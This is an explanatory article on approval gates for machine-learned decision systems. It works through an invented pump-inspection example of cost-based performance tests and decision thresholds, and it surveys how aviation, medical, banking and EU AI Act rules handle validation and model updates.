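# Approval gates for learned decision systems: performance tests, domain-knowledge checks and repeated expert review

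## What an approval gate is and what it decides

A learned decision system is software that makes or recommends operational decisions using a rule fitted to data rather than one written by a programmer. Such systems mark suspicious areas on X-ray images, rank loan applications and select machines for inspection. An approval gate is a point where a version of the system must pass stated checks before anyone may use it live. An organisation needs a gate before the first use and before each update, because retraining on new data produces a new rule, and the evidence about the old rule may not hold for the new one.

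The example used from here on is an invented plant that runs 2,000 pumps. Each month a model selects the pumps that mechanics will remove for inspection. Twenty pumps would fail before the next monthly decision if left in place. A missed failure costs the plant 100 units, a needless removal costs 2, and a correct removal costs nothing extra. The operational loss scores decisions by adding up these costs. Removing no pumps costs 20 × 100 = 2,000 units a month, and removing every pump costs 1,980 × 2 = 3,960. A model that caught 15 of the 20 failures but also made 150 needless removals would cost 5 × 100 + 150 × 2 = 800.

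### How the system gets its rule

Training starts with data. For the pumps, this might be five years of monthly records, with one row per pump per month listing vibration, temperature, running hours and whether the pump failed in the following month. The developers choose a model, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters (in a neural network, weights), and a loss function, which turns the model's errors on the records into a single number. For a neural network, the training program then changes the parameters in small steps, each meant to lower the loss, until the loss more or less stops falling. The fitted parameters are the decision rule.

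If the loss function counts every error the same, a model that never removes a pump looks excellent. It is wrong on only 20 of 2,000 cases, so it is 99 per cent accurate, but it costs the plant the full 2,000 units a month. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, explains that learning algorithms traditionally minimise the average loss over all the training data, which improves performance on common cases and worsens it on rare ones. Developers can correct for this with cost-sensitive learning, which weights each error by the harm it does.

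Chance also affects training, because a random number generator usually sets the parameters' starting values and the order in which the program works through the records. The number that starts the generator is called the random seed. With the same data, code and seed, developers can normally reproduce the same model. If they change only the seed, they get different parameters and sometimes different decisions.

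A model can score well on its training records by memorising their chance details, so developers measure it on held-out test data, which are records kept out of training. For the pumps, the obvious choice is the most recent months, because the live system will always face a month that was not in its training data. The National Academies recommend a stricter separation, in which a team that did not build the system writes its own data requirements and collects its own test data.

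### Why nobody can trace a specification through it

In conventional engineering, a designer starts from what the whole aircraft or plant must do, derives requirements for each subsystem, then uses those to derive requirements for each piece of code. An inspector can trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves. According to the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), however, a neural network may consist of thousands of weights performing basic arithmetic, and engineers cannot trace those weights to any higher-level requirement. The weights take the place of the lowest-level requirements, but no designer derived them.

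The National Academies similarly describe a learned component's specification as its set of training examples. That specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. For inputs between the examples, safety depends on assuming smoothness, roughly that a case between two known cases should get an answer between their answers.

Written requirements are still useful, but they apply only to the model's outputs. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) give the example of a self-driving car that must identify pedestrians in their correct position when it is 50 metres from a crossing. For the model, this means that no box it draws around a pedestrian in the camera image may be more than 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole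 pedestrian. A tester can measure this on thousands of images but cannot identify the weights that make the model meet the requirement.

Small models reduce the problem but do not remove it. *Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (2026) describes a maintenance system built on decision trees, which are branching chains of simple questions that an engineer can read. An engineer might see that a tree splits cases at 71 degrees, but the reason it splits there and not at 75 comes from the training records and is not in any specification.

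So most of the evidence has to come from examining what the system does. According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, assurance of learned systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance", and the replacement is unfinished. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on a three-year research project, still recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

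### What goes into the gate and what comes out

Three things go in: a candidate version, a stated use, and evidence.

The candidate version is the exact version submitted for approval, with its parameters fixed. The version already in use, if there is one, is the approved version. If the developers adjust the parameters after the tests, they have a new candidate, and the old results do not automatically apply to it.

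The stated use specifies which decisions the system will make or recommend, on which inputs, under which conditions, and what people will do with the output. It belongs in the file because the same model can be acceptable in one setting and dangerous in another. Hawkins and colleagues describe models that predicted deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19. The predictions were highly sensitive to each hospital's criteria for admitting patients to intensive care, which shifted with demand and capacity. They also note that a cancer-screening model may perform differently on different X-ray machines, so the file must name the permitted types.

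*Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (2025), a critical review of software that draws up work schedules, sorts the evidence for such software into levels by how close it comes to real operations. A simulation calibrated to an industrial site shows realism within the simulation. A test on stored operational records shows that the system is relevant to conditions that really occurred, though nobody has used its schedules. A bounded trial comes closer. One form is the silent trial, in which the system runs on live inputs and staff record its decisions without acting on them. Routine use is the top level, but even that does not establish that the system caused any improvement. The levels show how close a system has come to real operations but not how well it performed there, so a gate needs both facts.

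A named person or board with authority over the operation makes the decision, and this should not be the team that built the candidate. They compare the evidence with a pass mark fixed before testing. According to Hawkins and colleagues, criteria for acceptable risk can come from the performance of an existing system, published standards, and the views of experts and users who know the setting.

The board can approve the candidate, approve it with limits, send it back with a stated defect, or refuse it. Limits might, for example, restrict the system to pump models that appear in the training records or require a mechanic to confirm each removal. Repairing a defect may mean returning to a much earlier stage, since in the AMLAS process a failed verification can reopen the training, the data or the requirement itself. After a refusal the plant needs a fallback, the procedure that applies when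 the system is refused, suspended or outside its approved conditions. The fallback for an update can be the version already approved, while for a first approval it is whatever the plant did before, such as inspecting pumps on a fixed schedule.

A change that passes a test still needs approval. *Diviner* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing incidents in large-scale infrastructure, whose developers turn past failures into proposed changes to its operational knowledge. They replay each proposal on past incidents, removing the later-reviewed outcomes and discussion from the inputs so that these don't reveal the answer. A successful replay makes the proposal eligible for review by its owner but never publishes the change automatically. Diviner's changes are to written guidance rather than retrained parameters, but the same arrangement can easily be applied to retrained parameters.

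Lawmakers have spent the autumn of 2026 trying to find out whether the FAA put one of its own tools, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), through an approval gate. SMART draws on about 200 data streams to predict congestion and recommend scheduling changes. The FAA introduced it around Washington, D.C., on 21 September. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026) on 9 October, lawmakers asked whether the FAA had made a formal In-Service Decision before operational use, and if so who made it, when and on what basis. They also asked which AI models SMART uses, whether the agency had waived any safety review steps, and which metrics would decide the success of a 90-day evaluation that they understood would precede national use. The FAA extended SMART nationwide on 10 November, 50 days after introducing it around Washington. Ryan (2026) reported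 in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* that 24 House Democrats wrote two weeks later that they had received no substantive information proving the tool had been validated.

None of this shows that the FAA skipped its checks. The agency told reporters it would answer the lawmakers directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. It has also ruled out SMART as a contributor to a national ground stop on 13 November. But the October questions are a decent template for the records that should be kept from an approval gate.

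Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy publicly defended SMART on different grounds, calling it essentially "dumb AI" and stressing that controllers remain in charge. His defence concerns who approves each recommendation, whereas an approval gate decides whether to approve the version of the system that produces them all. A person who checks recommendations one at a time can catch a bad one, but would struggle to notice if a new version missed twice as many failures as the last. The October letter also cites automation bias, the tendency of people, especially when overworked, to rely too much on automated recommendations.

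### The three checks

A candidate can make errors and still pass the performance test, provided the resulting loss to the operation is small enough. *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (2022) states that machine learning systems "make mistakes by design", and sets the aim as a statistically controlled error on the decisions that the business wants to use. For the pumps, the test computes the monthly operational loss on held-out records and compares it with a pass mark well below 2,000 units.

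The knowledge check tests whether the candidate's decisions agree with what people in the field already hold to be true. They write this down as a knowledge base, a checkable record of limits, rules and physical laws. A good test score is not enough, because a model can be right for a bad reason. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background, which works as long as the test pictures have the same snow. The data may also lack needed information. Saley et al. (2025), writing about maintenance in nuclear plants, argue that large data sets do not suffice for accurate fault detection and that expert knowledge of the equipment has to guide the learning. Experts can state some of that knowledge directly. The maintenance system in *Human-in-the-Loop Large-Scale Predictive Maintenance of Workstations* (2022) collects explicit decision rules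 from them as well as corrected labels. A rule for the pumps might be that higher vibration, with all else equal, must never take a pump off the removal list.

In expert review, competent people examine how the candidate behaves and look for faults that neither the score nor the written rules anticipated. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) attributes the value of expertise to the errors it helps people catch, and gives no credit for human approval alone. Approval from a reviewer who could not have spotted the fault therefore adds nothing. Experts repeat the review after each maintenance interval, the time or amount of use between two scheduled re-approvals, because by then the pumps, the records and probably the model have changed.

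These checks are the common core of existing practice, and organisations draw them from several sources. For example, according to Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does not what it says*, US federal guidance on high-impact AI includes pre-deployment testing and periodic human review among its seven minimum practices.

### Frozen systems and systems that keep learning

A frozen system does not change in use. The FAA calls this "learned AI", which developers train offline, assure before use and monitor afterwards. The conditions it works in can still change. If the plant buys a new make of pump or starts pumping a thicker fluid, a rule fitted to the old records gets worse even though its parameters stay the same.

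Most operators will therefore want a frozen system with periodic updates. The developers collect records from live use, retrain offline, and submit a new candidate to the gate while the approved version stays in use. Under the FAA's approach, each new version goes through safety assurance, so developers can't release updates faster than they can assure them.

In-service learning, which the FAA calls "learning AI", continues during live use. If the pump model adjusted its parameters after every inspection, the board would have no fixed version to examine. The FAA concludes that each version of such a system cannot be qualified, so assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The board would then have to approve every version that the process might produce from future data. The FAA treats assurance of the learning process as a research topic, and warns that a system may adapt in ways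 that degrade its performance.

One known cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a system loses what it learned earlier as it learns something new. A model that monitors a pump could lose its ability to detect overheating after a winter of adapting to cold-weather faults. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023), written with military uses in mind, proposes an architecture that monitors the system, lets it adapt and recertifies it repeatedly. Its experiments support the monitoring and retraining parts but do not yet show that recertification can serve as an approval gate.

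The difference between periodic updates and in-service learning can be small. In the maintenance system built on decision trees, engineers correct unsuitable recommendations and the corrections feed back into the models. The system counts as frozen with periodic updates if each retrained model must be approved before use, and as learning in service if the corrections change live decisions immediately. The code may be almost identical in both cases.

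### Unstable learning

Learning is unstable if the resulting decisions change materially for reasons that should not matter, or if they keep shifting however long training goes on.

Suppose the plant trains its pump model twice on the same records and changes only the random seed. On the held-out month, each version removes 165 pumps, catches 15 of the 20 failures and costs 800 units, so both get the same score on the performance test. But only 90 pumps appear on both removal lists. For the other 75 pumps on each list, the seed determined whether the pump went to the workshop or stayed in service for another month.

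## What regulators require in aviation, medicine and banking

The pump plant can write the rules for its own approval gate. Aircraft manufacturers and medical-device companies need a regulator's permission before anyone uses their systems. Banks approve their own models, following supervisors' guidance that the banks are mostly free to adapt. The rules differ most on updates. A US medical-device company can get a series of future retrainings approved in advance, while an aircraft manufacturer has to assure the safety of each new version, and the industry has no agreed method for doing so.

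### Aviation in the United States

The FAA plans to approve frozen systems under its existing regulations, which specify outcomes rather than methods. A manufacturer must show that equipment performs its intended function and does not create an unacceptable hazard. An aircraft that already has an airworthiness certificate must be certified again before it can carry a learned system.

The amount of evidence the manufacturer needs depends on the possible effects of a failure. Engineers give each piece of aircraft software a design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The FAA also accepts more risk in some kinds of flying than in others. For example, Level D may be enough for a system that could make a small drone lose control, but it would be far too lenient for a system that could do the same to an airliner.

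Nobody has yet worked out how to reach the higher levels with a learned system. Engineers can no longer trace requirements through to code, and they also have trouble with failure analysis. They normally list the ways a part can fail and work out the effect of each, but the FAA warns that nobody may be able to identify the abnormal behaviour of a learned system in advance. It suggests extensive stress testing of the learned component, followed by tests of the system that contains it and of the whole aircraft.

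For now, the FAA decides what evidence it requires for each project and sets this out in issue papers written for the applicant. It wants companies to start with functions whose failure would have only minor effects, and with drones and experimental aircraft. This seems sensible while nobody knows what evidence would be enough for a level A function, but applicants can't look up the requirements before building a system. The FAA acknowledges that this uncertainty keeps products off the market.

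Any new version of a frozen system counts as a change. The FAA says that methods for assuring a revision should be proportionate, but it has not yet explained what that means for cases such as a network retrained on one extra month of data. If the operating conditions change but the system does not, the manufacturer handles the change under the continuous operational safety programme, which already tracks problems with aircraft in service.

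There is no route yet for approving systems that learn in service. The FAA says this may require new regulations, perhaps with active performance monitoring or recurrent certification. Recurrent certification would be similar to the expert review at each maintenance interval.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* came out in June 2026, but the research behind it ended in September 2024, and it does not fill the gap. It does assess run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the learned system during use and switches control to a trusted backup if the system leaves its safe limits. A good monitor limits the harm from bad decisions, but it doesn't show a board whether the candidate makes more of them than the approved version, so it can supplement the gate but not replace it.

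The roadmap, which covers aircraft and related systems, also leaves out AI meant to make airspace use more efficient. SMART, the FAA's congestion tool, therefore appears to fall outside the agency's own plan for assuring AI, and the lawmakers asking about its approval would need to look elsewhere for an answer.

### Aviation in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written down more of its requirements, but they are still proposals. On 10 November 2025 it published detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft for comment. EASA wrote them in response to the EU's AI Act, a general law that leaves most of the detail for aviation to aviation rules.

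EASA classifies AI by how it works with people. A level 1 system assists a person who makes the decision, a level 2 system decides or acts automatically under human oversight, and a level 3 system runs with little or no human intervention. EASA's 2025 proposal prepares the industry for levels 1 and 2, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). In aviation, the pump model would be level 1 as long as mechanics decided which pumps to remove.

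In a paper presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) outlines the evidence it expects. The applicant declares an operational domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, and shows that the system performs well enough there. Validation has to cover normal, abnormal and borderline conditions. The applicant also explains how it selected and labelled its data and how it will detect declining performance after deployment. EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs training, a way to override the system, and a role that somebody could realistically carry out when things go wrong.

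The same paper gives a rule for software tools, such as those airlines use in maintenance. A tool may not need approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that verification, the tool needs approval, with scrutiny that matches the risk. Mechanics don't fully verify the pump model's output, because they inspect only the 165 pumps it selects. Nobody inspects the 1,835 it leaves in place, and all the missed failures are among those.

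EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation, as AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) also reported. The proposal seems to be late. At the end of May 2026, the newest entry in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* was about aerodromes, and the September paper's list of EASA's recent work on AI doesn't include a second proposal. EASA did publish a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper on 3 June, which is guidance and a basis for later rules.

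Manufacturers are also waiting for an industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, has worked on the subject since 2019. If a regulator accepts the standard as a means of compliance, a manufacturer could follow a published process instead of negotiating its own.

The committee opened a draft of ED-324 for comment on 1 August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. It is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

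According to the aviation news outlet The Air Current, the first version of the standard will cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning, which uses examples with known correct answers. The pump model would qualify because every row in its records shows whether the pump failed. Systems trained by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and reward, won't be covered, but EUROCAE plans a separate report on that method for mid-2027. The first version also excludes in-service learning, so a manufacturer that wants it will have no standard to follow even if this one arrives on time.

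### Medicine

In the United States, a medical device, including software that counts as one, needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it goes on sale. There are three main routes. In a 510(k) submission, the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The De Novo route is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no comparable device on the market. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

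After a 510(k) clearance, the company needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in the intended use. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, which generally need a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The company documents smaller changes itself. Retraining can easily cross these thresholds, so a company that retrained its model every few months could have to file with the FDA repeatedly.

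A company can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA together with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the company can release any update that follows the plan without seeking authorisation again. In effect, the company operates an approval gate whose design the FDA has approved. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA's recommendations for AI are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), final guidance that it reissued in August 2025 with the same three-part plan.

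The first example in the guidance is hypothetical software for an intensive-care unit. It analyses heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies.

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends that the list contain a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. The company has to say how often it expects to update, whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether every hospital will get the same version. For the alarm software, the planned change is to achieve a significantly lower false-alarm rate while keeping sensitivity (the share of real emergencies that trigger the alarm) within a fixed margin of the original device's.

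The guidance leaves the numbers blank. If the original device caught 90 per cent of emergencies and the margin was 2 percentage points, the manufacturer would have to show statistically that a retrained version catches at least 88 per cent. Catching 89 per cent of 200 emergencies in a test would not be enough, because with so few cases the true figure could easily be 86 per cent.

In the modification protocol, the company describes how it will collect data and retrain, test and release the model. It fixes the acceptance criteria in advance and keeps the test data away from the people and programs that do the training. It compares each new version with both the last version and the original device. The comparison with the original matters more, because if each version only had to come within 2 percentage points of the one before, five passing updates could lower sensitivity from 90 per cent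 to 80.

If a version fails its test and the company can't resolve the failure, the company must record the result and may not release the version. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, presumably something like a fault in the test equipment. This exception is reasonable, but a company could abuse it, because repeated tests make a lucky pass more likely. The protocol also covers how the company will inform users and monitor the device after release. The FDA's suggested questions include whether the company has criteria for going back to an earlier version.

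In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. It compares the device with each change made separately against the unchanged device, and explains how its tests control the risks. It also has to consider how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. For the alarm software, the company might check whether a model with fewer false alarms overall would miss more emergencies among the kinds of patients who are rare in the training data.

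The guidance then describes two retrainings of the alarm software. In one, false alarms fall, sensitivity stays within the margin, and the manufacturer releases the update without a new submission. In the other, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins, which the original could not do. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this ability because its plan had no method for testing such predictions.

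Good results from a different method don't satisfy the plan either. In another example, a manufacturer follows its plan to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to use a different reference standard (the procedure for deciding what the correct answers are). This manufacturer needs a new submission too. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

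The FDA is more open to in-service learning than the FAA. In its guidance, the FDA says it will consider plans for devices whose models update automatically. It suggests that companies set limits on how far automatic updates can go and discuss them with the agency early. Such a plan would be one way to meet the FAA's condition that assurance must address the learning itself. This is still more a possibility than an established practice, and none of the guidance's six examples involves a device that updates its own model.

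The main developments of 2026 have been peripheral to this system. On 18 August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images, and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The agency had planned to finalise guidance on change plans for all medical devices, not just those with AI, according to its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. AI is also among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

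### Banking

US banks use learned systems for tasks such as scoring loan applicants and detecting fraud. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued SR 26-2, new guidance on such models. It replaced SR 11-7, issued in 2011. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), says the guidance will be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

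Banks validate their own models, and no regulator approves each one. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides validation into three parts. Validators assess the model's conceptual soundness by examining its design, assumptions and choice of data. In outcomes analysis, they compare its outputs with what happened, for example by checking how many borrowers defaulted against how many the model predicted. In ongoing monitoring, they check whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

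Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank may use a model before validating it if the business need is urgent. In that case, the bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them and add controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. For example, a bank might let an unvalidated credit model decide only small loans for the first three months. This resembles the "approve with limits" option at the pump plant's gate, except that the bank sets the limits before it has most of the evidence.

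The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts with enough expertise to find a model's problems, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. An analyst who finds a serious fault but cannot delay the launch does not provide effective challenge. A bank doesn't need a separate validation department, because the regulators care more about the rigour of the review than about how the bank is organised.

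When a model relies heavily on expert judgement, the regulators also recommend using outcomes analysis to test how good that judgement was. The pump plant could test its mechanics' rules the same way, by checking how many of the pumps that the rules picked out went on to fail.

How often a bank validates a model depends on the model's purpose and method, the available data, and how often and how much the model changes. There is no fixed interval between reviews and no fixed definition of a change. If a model's performance differs greatly from expectations, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop it. Using a model for a new purpose calls for further analysis even if the model itself is unchanged. For models that hardly affect the business, a bank may only keep a list, monitor performance and watch for signs that the models have become important.

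The guidance has no specific rule on in-service learning, so a bank does not need a regulator's approval to use it. How often a bank should validate a model depends partly on how often the model changes, so a credit model that changed every day would presumably need almost continuous validation. The regulators don't describe how to do that.

SR 26-2 is also not binding. The Federal Reserve says banks will not face supervisory criticism simply for not following it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. A bank that skips validation may therefore hear nothing from supervisors until it loses a lot of money, at which point it could be in serious difficulty. This lets a careful bank focus its effort where the risk is, but does little to make a careless bank validate its models before something goes wrong.

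The largest gap in the guidance is probably that it excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, though it covers other AI models. The regulators call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to decide on suitable controls. If a bank replaced an ordinary credit-scoring model with an agent built on a language model, the guidance would no longer cover the system, even though the loans and applicants would be the same and the agent would very likely be harder to validate.

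### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies across sectors, and its strictest rules for operational systems cover those it classes as high-risk, which fall into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including employment, education and credit assessment. The second covers products regulated under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, where AI that serves as a safety component can be high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. Before a system goes on the market, a conformity assessment must establish whether it meets these requirements.

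None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Lawmakers cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original general start date of 2 August, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

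Under Article 43 of the Act, a provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes to it do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the time of the first assessment.

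This is much like the FDA's change plan, and it means that EU law will allow in-service learning within stated limits. However, FDA staff read a medical-device company's plan before authorising it. Under the AI Act, biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that involve an outside assessment body, so the provider of a credit-scoring model will write its own plan and also judge whether it is good enough.

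The transition rule lets a high-risk system that was lawfully on the market before the new dates stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. A company with an old credit model therefore has a reason to put off improving it. The European Union explains this rule in the amendment's recitals but gives no test there for whether routine retraining is a significant design change. This matters for learned systems because retraining could make them subject to the new requirements.

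The amendment also clarifies that a system meant only to optimise performance or add convenience does not have a safety function, but can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. A pump model that only saves repair costs would probably fall outside the definition, but it might fall within it if a pump failure the model missed could scald a worker.

Some products are subject to lighter versions of these rules. Only a few articles of the Act apply directly to aviation. The high-risk requirements apply through aviation law, so EASA is writing its own specifications. The July amendment created a similar arrangement for machinery. For medical devices, the European Commission (2025) has proposed changing the list of product laws in Annex I as part of a wider reform, so the rules may change before the 2028 date.

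### Which of the three checks each regulator asks for

Every regulator discussed here wants some form of performance test. Domain-knowledge checks are much less common. The closest equivalent is the assessment of conceptual soundness in banking, which examines a model's assumptions but not its decisions. Even in banking, regulators accept that comparing a model with others may sometimes be more practical than assessing its theory. An organisation that wants a full domain-knowledge check will mostly have to design its own.

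Regulators also commonly require some form of expert review, but they mostly tie repeat reviews to changes in the system or to monitoring results. A frozen pump model could run for several years in slowly changing conditions without triggering another review, especially if the monitoring was poor. A review at a fixed maintenance interval would go beyond what most of these rules require.

| Rules | Performance test | Knowledge check | Expert review | In-service learning |
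|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, aircraft | Yes, stricter where failure does more harm | No separate check | By the FAA, with safety assurance for each new version | Research topic, no route yet |
| EASA, proposed | Yes, within the declared operational domain | No separate check | By the aviation authority, with monitoring after deployment | Outside the first version of ED-324 |
| FDA, medical devices | Yes, against criteria fixed in the plan | No separate check | By the FDA for the device and plan, then by the company for planned updates | Possible, case by case |
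| SR 26-2, US banks | Yes, through outcomes analysis | Partly, through conceptual soundness | By the bank's own objective experts, as often as the model warrants | No specific rule |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems from December 2027 | Yes, for accuracy and robustness | No separate check | Conformity assessment, often by the provider, repeated after a substantial modification | Possible within changes determined in advance |

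## Setting the performance test from operational requirements

Regulators ask for a performance test but mostly leave the applicant to choose the numbers, and the pump plant has to choose its own too. Its managers might begin with a requirement such as "fewer breakdowns than now, without swamping the workshop". Developers can't run that as a test, and managers often can't judge the measures developers offer instead. One of the four data scientists interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Vogelsang and Borg, 2019) said that customers don't understand the performance measures. Both sides understand costs, so the plant can start by estimating what its errors cost.

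### Pricing the errors

Each month the plant decides whether to remove each pump or leave it. The costs set earlier, 100 units for a missed failure and 2 for a needless removal, are the amounts above what the plant would have paid with perfect foresight. A correct removal adds nothing to the loss because a pump about to fail needs repair anyway. With M missed failures and F needless removals, the month's operational loss is 100M + 2F.

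These prices are averages. Losing a pump that feeds a whole production line might cost 400 units, and the plant can give that pump its own price. Pumps that back each other up are harder to price. If either one can keep a line running, losing both in the same month costs far more than two separate failures, so the plant would have to price the pair together. The managers should also write down how many pumps the workshop can inspect, because a limit on removals changes how the plant turns the model's output into a decision.

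### The decision threshold

A trained model usually gives each pump a probability of failure, and somebody has to decide how high that probability must be before mechanics remove the pump. The two prices settle this. If a pump's probability of failure is p, leaving it in place costs 100p on average. Removing it costs 2 units if it would have survived, so the average is 2(1 − p). Removal is cheaper when 2(1 − p) is less than 100p, which means when p is above 2/102, or about 2 per cent. In general, the threshold is

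$$p = \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

where C_false is the cost of a needless removal and C_miss is the cost of a missed failure. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits the rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan, and adds that each case can have its own threshold if costs differ between cases. For the pump that costs 400 units to lose, the threshold is about 0.5 per cent.

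A 2 per cent threshold can reduce costs even though it removes many pumps that would not have failed. Out of 100 pumps with a 3 per cent risk, 97 would have survived the month, but removing all 100 costs 194 units, compared with 300 for leaving them in place.

Software often sets the threshold at 50 per cent by default, which is correct only if a false alarm and a missed case cost the same. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) measures the effect on a standard data set about telephone customers who may cancel their contracts. On 1,409 test customers, a model with the default threshold cost the company $311,496. Lowering the threshold to 4 per cent, without retraining the model, reduced the cost to $59,300. At that threshold, the model identified almost 99 per cent of the customers who left, although about 65 per cent of the customers it flagged would have stayed.

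The formula assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that about 2 in 100 of the pumps it rates at 2 per cent fail. If the model rates pumps at 1 per cent and 4 per cent of them fail, the plant will leave many pumps in place that it should remove. In medicine, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) warns that poor calibration can make a model worse than treating everyone or treating no one. Developers can recalibrate the model, or they can try many thresholds on past records and keep the cheapest. They must not use the test records for either, because the result would fit the chance details of those records.

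The formula also assumes that the workshop can handle every pump above the threshold. If it has room for only 100 pumps a month, the plant should rank the pumps by expected saving and remove the top 100. The test should then compute the loss from those 100 removals.

### The pass mark

Suppose the plant's current inspection routine catches 70 per cent of failures (its sensitivity) and removes 4 per cent of healthy pumps (its false-alarm rate). A candidate version catches 80 per cent of failures and removes 5 per cent of healthy pumps. The table compares them with the two policies that need no information.

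| Policy | Failures missed | Needless removals | Accuracy | Operational loss per month | Net benefit, in failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never remove a pump | 20 | 0 | 99.0% | 2,000 | 0 |
| Present practice | 6 | 79 | 95.7% | 758 | 12.4 |
| Candidate version | 4 | 99 | 94.9% | 598 | 14.0 |
| Remove every pump | 0 | 1,980 | 1.0% | 3,960 | −19.6 |

Accuracy ranks the first three policies in exactly the wrong order. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy is a special case of the operational loss that weights both kinds of error equally. Developers are still most likely to offer accuracy as their measure. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three.

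The natural pass mark is 758, the loss under the present routine. Beating 2,000, the loss from leaving every pump alone, would prove little because the plant does not intend to do that. The model described earlier, with a loss of 800, would fail even though it catches 15 failures and the present routine catches 14. The plant should also add the candidate's running costs to its loss, and check that the workshop can handle the 115 removals a month the candidate would require, up from 93.

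Medical researchers often use a related score called net benefit. It counts the true positives (here, failures caught) and subtracts the false positives (needless removals) at a discount that depends on the threshold t:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For the pumps, t/(1 − t) is 0.02, so 50 needless removals cancel out one caught failure. The candidate's monthly total is 16 − 99 × 0.02, or about 14 failures, as in the table. Dividing by the number of cases, n, gives a net benefit of 0.007. Net benefit always ranks policies in the same order as the operational loss, but it requires only the ratio between the two costs. This is useful in medicine, where few people want to put a price on a missed cancer.

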